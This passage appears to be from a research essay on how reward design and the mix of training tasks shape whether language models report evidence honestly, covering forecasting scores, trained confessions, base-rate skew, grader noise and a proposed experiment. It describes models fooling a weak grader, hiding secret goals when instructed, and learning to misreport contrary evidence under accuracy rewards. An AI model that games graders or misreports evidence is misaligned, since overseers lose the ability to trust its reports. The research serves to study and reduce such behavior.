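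On 265 test questions, its Brier penalty was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is too small to rank the two with confidence. If the score uses the ordinary Brier scale, always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25, so the test must have been very hard.

The trained model's lead was widest on questions where bettors had not settled on an outcome, which are unpredictable in the sense that public information does not already favor one answer. But this result concerns forecast quality, and it has a simple explanation unrelated to honesty. If the public odds are 98% and correct, a model that copies them has an expected penalty of only 0.02, so better research can hardly reduce it. When the odds are 50%, the penalty for copying them is 0.25, which leaves much more room to improve.

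A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal on average, but each real event has only one outcome. Suppose an event with a 70% chance of happening does happen. Across many such questions, a model scores best by saying 70%, because some of the events will not happen. But if training repeats the same question many times, the model can memorize the outcome and score best by saying 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after long training, and memorization may be the reason. Stopping training early helps, and *Do Your Own Research* used each training question only once.

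Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, raise the related concern that rewarding a single result can teach a model to rationalize what happened. They also note that the answers to old questions may already be in the model's pretraining data. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this second problem by asking about events that have not happened yet and rewarding the model once the result is known. Over eight days of this training, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

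These experiments compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so they do not show whether a poor forecast came from weak evidence, poor reasoning or a misreport. *Do Your Own Research* comes with records of every attempt, so a researcher could distinguish these causes by comparing each forecast with the pages the model had read.

### Training models to admit what they did

A developer can instead reward the model for an honest account of its behavior, as OpenAI did with confessions. In each confession, the model lists the instructions it had to follow, judges whether its answer met each one, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the confession without establishing for certain whether the model complied. OpenAI argues that the training still works because giving a true account with supporting evidence is easier than inventing a false one that passes inspection.

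The 4.4% rate of unconfessed violations is a share of all test cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed about 9% of its violations.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the confession reward can produce honest confessions even when the grader is weak. OpenAI deliberately used a grader that the model could fool for both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to fool it in the main answer, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Over the same period, its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure. Admitting the trick was an easy way to score well on the confession and did not lower the reward for the main answer.

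In most of OpenAI's tests, however, the failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough rather than less deceptive. Reinforcement learning can correct a lie only if the model sometimes tells it during training. If every confession the model produces is already honest, honesty does not raise any confession's score above the group's average, so the training does not reinforce it.

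Confessions concern what the model did, so scoring them does not depend on noisy later outcomes. A skewed base rate could still distort the reward if the scorer relied on it. Suppose a model follows 99% of its instructions and the scorer cannot see whether it followed a particular one. A scorer that judged by the base rate would reward "I complied" even in the 1% of cases where the model did not, just as an accuracy reward favors "no fault" on a flagged pump. Requiring evidence should reduce this risk, but OpenAI's account does not compare instructions that models rarely break with ones they often break.

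Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether admitting small errors would lead a model to reveal something more serious. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, using examples of the desired replies rather than rewards. In each conversation, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The model's first answer is wrong in half of the conversations.

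They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep the goal confidential. This resembles the reporter's situation, because the model's instructions contain information that the questioner lacks. Before fine-tuning, the model always denied having a secret goal when the questioner asked directly. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to having one, and it rarely claimed one when it had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

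The model's admissions were about what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Asking about harm worked less well than asking directly about hidden goals, partly because some of the goals were undesirable but not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also trained the model to make the errors and admit them at the same time, so their main result cannot separate the effect of practice at admitting errors from the effect of training to make them.

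True and false answers were equally common in the fine-tuning conversations, and half of the test runs had a secret goal, so the model could not have guessed the right admission from a base rate in either setting. In ordinary use, secret goals should be much rarer. If one run in 1,000 had such a goal and the model falsely confessed in 1% of the others (the highest rate Li and colleagues observed), there would be about ten false admissions for every true one.

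## Choosing the mix of tasks for honesty training

A developer can make honest reports more rewarding by choosing tasks whose outcomes are hard to guess in advance but nearly certain once the model has read the evidence. When outcomes are easy to guess without the evidence, a model rewarded for accuracy earns more by ignoring evidence that contradicts the guess. But a model that can tell the two kinds of task apart may report honestly on one and misreport on the other, and changing the reward can then help more than changing the mix.

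### The quantity the theories share

Much of the disagreement between the theories depends on the probability *a* that the outcome will match the evidence. Under an accuracy reward, an honest report of the evidence earns *a* on average and a false one earns 1 − *a*, so honesty earns 2*a* − 1 more. In the basic theory of reputation, a reporter with a trusting evaluator also does best to tell the truth when *a* is above one half. When only the fear of being caught deters lying, 2*a* − 1 is how much a lie raises the chance that the report and the outcome won't match.

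A skewed base rate lowers *a* for contrary evidence, while outcome noise lowers it for all evidence. The table shows both effects on contrary evidence. (At a base rate of 50% neither outcome is more common, so the figures apply to evidence for either.)

| Base rate of the common outcome | How often the evidence is right | Chance that contrary evidence is borne out | Gain from honesty | Accuracy of the best single answer |
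|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 0.36 | 95% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | −0.71 | 90% |

A model can answer the tasks in both the top and bottom rows correctly at least 90% of the time, so both are predictable in the everyday sense. But the incentive for honesty is strongest in the top row, where the model needs the evidence to predict the outcome, and the incentive to misreport is strongest in the bottom row, where it predicts just as well without the evidence.

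Partisan cheap talk depends instead on how widely the reporter's best estimates vary compared with its bias. These estimates also vary most when the outcome is uncertain beforehand and the evidence is precise. Under the partisan theory, the better tasks are therefore those whose outcomes are hard to predict before seeing the evidence. The outcomes of the same tasks can be easy to predict after seeing it, which makes them good choices under the theory of detection too.

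This account does not cover every case. Contests can reward contrary evidence even when *a* is low, and an evaluator who knows how bad evidence arises may give extra credit for a surprising report that turns out to be correct. In Davies's game, better evidence can make an expert less willing to reveal it. The account should fit best when a program grades each answer only against the outcome, because that setup has none of these features.

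### One rule for every task

Suppose the evidence is right 75% of the time whichever outcome occurs, as in the crystal-ball game. A model that always reports its evidence earns 0.75 per task on average, while one that always names the more common outcome earns *q*, that outcome's base rate. The advantage of honest reporting is therefore 0.75 − *q* per task, which is 0.15 at a base rate of 60% and −0.05 at 80%.

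If a share *s* of the tasks has a base rate of 80% and the rest have 60%, the average gain from honesty is

0.15(1 − *s*) − 0.05*s* = 0.15 − 0.20*s*

Honesty has the higher average reward as long as the average base rate across tasks is below 75%. Only the average matters, because the gain from honesty falls linearly as the base rate rises. One task with a 60% base rate therefore offsets three at 80%, and one at 50% offsets five.

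This calculation assumes that the model follows the same rule on every task. Suppose the common outcome occurs 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 60% of the time on the other half. Always reporting the evidence scores 0.75 on average and always naming the common outcome scores 0.70, but reporting the evidence only on the 60% tasks scores 0.775. A model that can tell the tasks apart therefore scores highest by misreporting on the 80% tasks, however few there are.

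Language models can often infer roughly what the base rate is from a prompt, such as one about cracked bearings or a rare disease. The training algorithm also compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward for honesty on one task does not directly reinforce honesty on another. Honesty can spread between tasks only because the same parameters produce the answers to both. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a reasoning model was trained, warns that a model can learn a shortcut when the grader rewards a skewed distribution of answers. Xu et al. likewise warn that rewarding forecasts only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, encourage models to rely on base rates.

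A developer could make the tasks harder to tell apart by giving the machines invented names and omitting their failure rates. If "fault" were also the more common outcome in half the tasks and "no fault" in the other half, a model that always gave the same answer would be right only half the time. But the model will later work on tasks with obvious base rates, and its honesty may not carry over to them.

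### A mix that researchers have tested

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the share of unanswerable problems in a real training set. They trained four small models on competition mathematics and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The reward was 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

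After training on solvable problems alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, it declined 85%. The effect carried over to unanswerable factual questions, which the model declined 99% of the time instead of 9%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

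A model that could always recognize an unanswerable problem would do best to decline it whatever the mix. The share still mattered, probably because it determined how much practice the models had at declining. Too high a share can make indiscriminate refusal worthwhile. If a model solves a share *A* of the solvable problems and a share *u* of all problems is unanswerable, declining everything earns *u* and attempting everything earns (1 − *u*)*A*. Declining everything earns more when

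*u* > *A*/(1 + *A*)

This limit is about 35% for a model that solves 55% of solvable problems. The accuracy of one such model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from about 55% to 45% when half of its training problems were unanswerable.

Shi and colleagues did not test the models on answerable factual questions, so the 99% figure may partly reflect a habit of declining factual questions. Also, a model given an unanswerable problem lacks evidence, which is different from having contrary evidence and hiding it. Their experiment shows that the mix of tasks can change what a model admits, but they didn't test the effect of a skewed base rate.

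### How quickly outcomes expose an error

Tasks with nearly certain outcomes have an advantage that the calculation of incentives leaves out. Each outcome says more about whether a stated probability was right. Suppose the true probability is *p* and the model states *p* + *d*. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the model's penalty exceeds that of an honest answer by

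(*p* + *d* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(*p* − *x*)

The average of this difference is *d*², and its standard deviation is 2*d*√[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Over *n* independent outcomes, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. Setting *d*² equal to two standard errors gives

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Detecting an error of 0.1 in the model's stated probability takes 400 outcomes when the true probability is 0.5, and 76 when the true probability is 0.95 and the model states 0.85. These figures are illustrative, because a training algorithm updates the model without a statistical test and can learn from many related tasks at once.

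When base rates are skewed, contrary evidence is rare and moves the probability less, so this advantage doesn't necessarily favor skewed base rates. The next table applies the formula to the test for cracked bearings and shows how many pumps it takes to expose a model that hides a flag by stating the base rate.

| Share of pumps with a crack | Error from hiding the flag | Flagged pumps needed | All pumps needed |
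|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 | 10 | 23 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 55 | 410 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 260 | 2,500 |

Low outcome noise, by contrast, makes hidden evidence much easier to expose. With a base rate of 50%, exposing it takes about 4 outcomes if the evidence is right 95% of the time and about 380 if it is right 60% of the time. Tasks that are predictable only with the evidence are therefore better for learning speed as well as for incentives.

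A developer who also needs noisy tasks can include more of them in the mix. *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that first trains a trial model on equal numbers of examples from each field. It then sets each field's share based on the square root of how long the trial model took to reach its lowest error there, which keeps the shares from differing too much. Under a similar rule, the mix would include about 2.3 times as many tasks that need 400 outcomes as tasks that need 76.

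### When noise teaches overconfidence

A detail of the training algorithm can also make a model misstate its beliefs on noisy tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer's score with its group's average, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models overconfident about uncertain outcomes.

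Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the group contains two answers, 80% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% answer does better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it does not, so it scores 0.01 worse on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training reinforces the 90% answer because it wins four comparisons out of five.

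Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities and on the results of gene-editing experiments. With the division, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 0.24 on the simulated questions and 0.29 on the experiments. Without it, the gaps were 0.002 and 0.04, and the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions hardly changed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports the same problem with real events. With the division, 39% of a model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 8% without it. A developer who noticed such overconfidence might remove the noisy tasks, even though the algorithm caused it.

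Another way to reduce noise is to replace the outcome with a better estimate of its probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests using prediction market odds when there are few similar events to learn from, and outcomes when there are many. It describes an earlier system that counted a forecast as correct if it lay between the market's probability and a value 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. But if the model has evidence that the market lacks, rewarding agreement with the market would penalize the model for reporting that evidence, much as forecasters who worry about their reputation move towards the common expectation.

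### Noise that slows learning and noise that reverses it

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines how outcome noise affects learning when a grader sometimes rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. It defines *J* as the probability that a right answer is rewarded minus the probability that a wrong one is. Noise mainly slows learning when *J* is positive, but the model comes to favor wrong answers when *J* is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary at *J* = 0.

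If the right answer is an honest report of the evidence and the grader checks only the outcome, *J* equals *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, which is the gain from honesty in the theories above. A positive average over all tasks can mask tasks where *J* is negative. When 5% of pumps are cracked, the test result matches the pump's condition 89.5% of the time, so *a* is 0.895 and *J* is 0.79 overall. On flagged pumps alone, *J* is −0.41, so training would teach the model to hide the flags even though the grader looked reliable on average.

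Researchers disagree about how much harm noise does when the grader is right more often than not. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares several kinds of noise and model, and its results are consistent with the view that such noise mainly affects how fast a model learns. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier reassuring results relied on training data that was supposed to be all wrong but contained correct answers. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Ordinary human errors in database-query tasks reduced accuracy by 5–12%, and improved algorithms did not remove the damage.

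The mathematics result concerns labels that are all wrong, which explains part of the disagreement. The database result suggests that ordinary labeling errors also reduce performance within a realistic amount of training. These studies measured whether models solved problems, so they don't show how noise affects honesty.

### Balancing outcomes

A developer can remove the skew by training on equal numbers of common and rare outcomes. *ARENA* (2026) did this for models that predict strong solar flares, which are rare. Without balancing, the models predicted "no flare" for nearly every observation. Discarding some quiet periods from the training data gave the best results, and the test data kept the true proportion of flares.

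Balancing the factory's training set would mean removing uncracked pumps until half of those left were cracked. A flagged pump in that set would then have an 89% chance of being cracked, so an accuracy reward would favor reporting the flag.

When the model is used in the real factory, only 30% of flagged pumps are cracked, but the model has learned to report 89%. Someone who knows both base rates can convert the 89% back to 30%. Without that correction, the 89% is faithful to the evidence but far too high as an estimate of the chance that a flagged pump is cracked.

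Giving rare outcomes more weight has the same effect. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied chest X-ray models that gave cases of pneumonia 99 times the weight of others. If the true probability is *p*, the best probability for such a model to state is

99*p*/(99*p* + 1 − *p*)

The model gives 92% to a case with a 10% chance of pneumonia, 99% to one with a 50% chance and 99.9% to one with a 90% chance. It gains little from learning to distinguish the last two, so the weights also weaken its incentive to learn from the X-ray.

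Autor and colleagues therefore trained models without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. Their weighted error on pneumonia was on average 7% lower than that of models trained directly on the weighted error. The improvement was 4% when the weights instead offset how rare each condition was, which is the case closest to balancing outcomes.

These results do not contradict *ARENA*, which compared balancing with weighting and with no adjustment. A model that gives likely flares a 20% chance and unlikely ones 1% would also predict "no flare" every time, even though its probabilities contain useful evidence. Correcting the probabilities afterwards looks safer than balancing when a model can state them. The case for balancing is stronger when the model must answer with a single word, because no later correction can recover the evidence. Both studies trained image models, so the effects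 may differ in size for language models.

### Oversampling contrary evidence

Adding more flagged pumps to the training set does not change the incentive, because 30% of them are cracked however many the developer adds. Under an accuracy reward, the model would get more practice at answering "no fault" after a flag. To make "fault" the better answer, the developer would also have to select pumps by outcome, counting each cracked flagged pump at least 2.4 times, because there are 95 sound flagged pumps for every 40 cracked ones.

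Oversampling is more useful when the reward already favors honesty. Under the Brier score, exposing a hidden flag at a base rate of 5% takes 55 flagged pumps. If half of the training pumps are flagged, the developer needs about 110 pumps in total instead of 410. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) adjusts the rewards for different kinds of task instead of choosing some tasks more often. Multiplying all the rewards for a task by the same number has the same limit as oversampling, because it doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward.

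More practice also does little if the model never gives the honest answer. *ReCon* (2026) trains models on questions where documents conflict with each other or with what the model remembers, and gives extra attempts to whichever kind of conflict the model handles worse. When every attempt has failed, the method returns to an uncertain point in one of them and tries a different continuation, because starting again from scratch is of limited use. The same technique might help a model that always hides contrary evidence, since a document that contradicts a model's memory is much like such evidence.

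### Dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard

Many developers remove tasks that a model always or never solves, because its answers to such a task all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains models to analyze data, has the model try each task eight times and keeps those it solves 10% to 80% of the time.

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason for this. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the distance between its current behavior and the best behavior for that reward is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave it 16 tries at each problem. Its average score on five tests was 26.3% without a filter and 30.1% when they kept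 only training problems with success rates between 30% and 70%. Dropping only the easy problems or only the hard ones did not help.

In mathematics, a low success rate means that the problem is hard for the model, but when outcomes are noisy, it can reflect chance instead. A model that guesses "heads" half the time will predict a coin toss correctly 50% of the time, so the task looks ideal for training even though there is nothing to learn. Selecting tasks by success rate could therefore fill the mix with noise.

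The same filter can also conceal misreporting. A model that always answers "no fault" succeeds every time on a flagged pump that is sound and fails every time on one that is cracked, so the filter removes all the flagged pumps. The algorithm would have learned nothing from them anyway, but a developer who looked only at the remaining tasks would not see that the model never reports a flag. It would be better to filter by how often the report matches the test log. Tasks on which the report never matches would then need separate treatment, such as showing the model examples of honest reports.

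### Separate questions and better rewards

The developer can avoid much of this problem by asking for the evidence and the conclusion separately. The factory's form could have one box for the test result and another for the probability of a crack. The grader would check the test result against the log and score the probability against what the mechanics find. The base rate would still affect the probability, but it would no longer give the model a reason to falsify the test result. This works only if the developer has the log during training. The model might also learn to be honest only when it sees the form, so the developer would need to test it on ordinary questions without the form.

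Changing the reward is the more general solution. A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal at every base rate, so the mix of tasks doesn't change which answer is best, though it still affects how fast the model learns and how much reward it loses by misreporting. RLCR, a training method from Damani and colleagues, also makes honesty optimal at every base rate.

A badly designed reward does more damage in some mixes than in others. Tan and colleagues trained a small model on questions with two sources removed at random, so some lacked necessary evidence. They compared an accuracy reward with one that also included a Brier penalty at twice the proper weight. The penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The flaw might not have shown up in a mix with few hard or noisy tasks.

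The developer can also reward improvement over a simple forecast, and *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* includes such a reward among several. If the reward is the Brier penalty of a fixed forecast, such as the base rate, minus the model's own penalty, the best answer stays the same and a model that repeats the base rate gets zero reward. But the developer must let the reward go below zero. Otherwise, a model could claim certainty of a crack after every flag and get a large reward when it was right and no penalty when it was wrong.

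### An experiment to test the mix

Researchers could test the effect of the mix by training a language model on short inspection logs for invented machines. They would draw each machine's condition and test result from known probabilities, as Bereket and Leskovec did for their simulated questions. The test result would normally be right three times in four, as in the game of Meloso and colleagues. The prompt would ask "What did the test show?", so a false answer would be a misreport, not an honest conclusion. However, the grader would reward answers that match the machine's true condition.

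The table lists five training sets and shows where the model should report contrary evidence honestly if it follows one rule for all tasks, and where it should if it adapts to each base rate.

| Training set | Base rate visible | Honest if the model follows one rule | Honest if the model adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at 70% | Yes | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Half at 60%, half at 80% | Yes | Everywhere | Only at 60% |
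| Half at 60%, half at 80% | No | Everywhere | Cannot adapt |
| All tasks at 80% | Yes | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| All tasks at 80%, evidence right 95% of the time | Yes | Everywhere | Everywhere |

The first two sets have the same average base rate, so any difference between them would show that the model adapts. The last two have the same base rate but different outcome noise. "Fault" should be the common outcome in half the training runs and "no fault" in the rest, in case the model prefers one of the words. Before training, the model should give both answers often enough for the algorithm to compare them.

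The researchers could then repeat the second set with a Brier score and with a reward for matching the log. They could also adapt the bonus test suggested for the crystal-ball game, adding 0.48 for each report of the rare outcome on the 80% tasks. The bonus would raise the gain from honesty about contrary evidence from −0.14 to about 0.33, the same as on the 60% tasks, but would be too small to make inventing such evidence worthwhile.

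The main measure would be the share of contrary test results that the model reports as the common outcome. The researchers should also count how often it misreports results that agree with the base rate, to detect random errors. Separately, they should ask it to copy the result, to check whether it read the log correctly. If a model states probabilities, they could calculate the likelihood ratio from them and check whether it is 3. To detect a difference of 12 percentage points, the size of the laboratory effect, at two standard errors, they would need about 135 contrary results per condition. They would also need several training runs per condition, because runs differ by chance.

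The final tests should give no reward and use tasks the model has not seen in training. Some could keep the inspection logs but raise the base rate to 95%. Others could use blood tests or company accounts, ask for a free-form summary, which would let the model omit the evidence, or say that nobody will learn the outcome. If the model that was trained on the visible mix of 60% and 80% tasks reported contrary evidence honestly in all of these tests, developers could offset skewed tasks with more even ones. If it hid contrary evidence whenever the base rate was high, they would need to change the reward on the skewed tasks.
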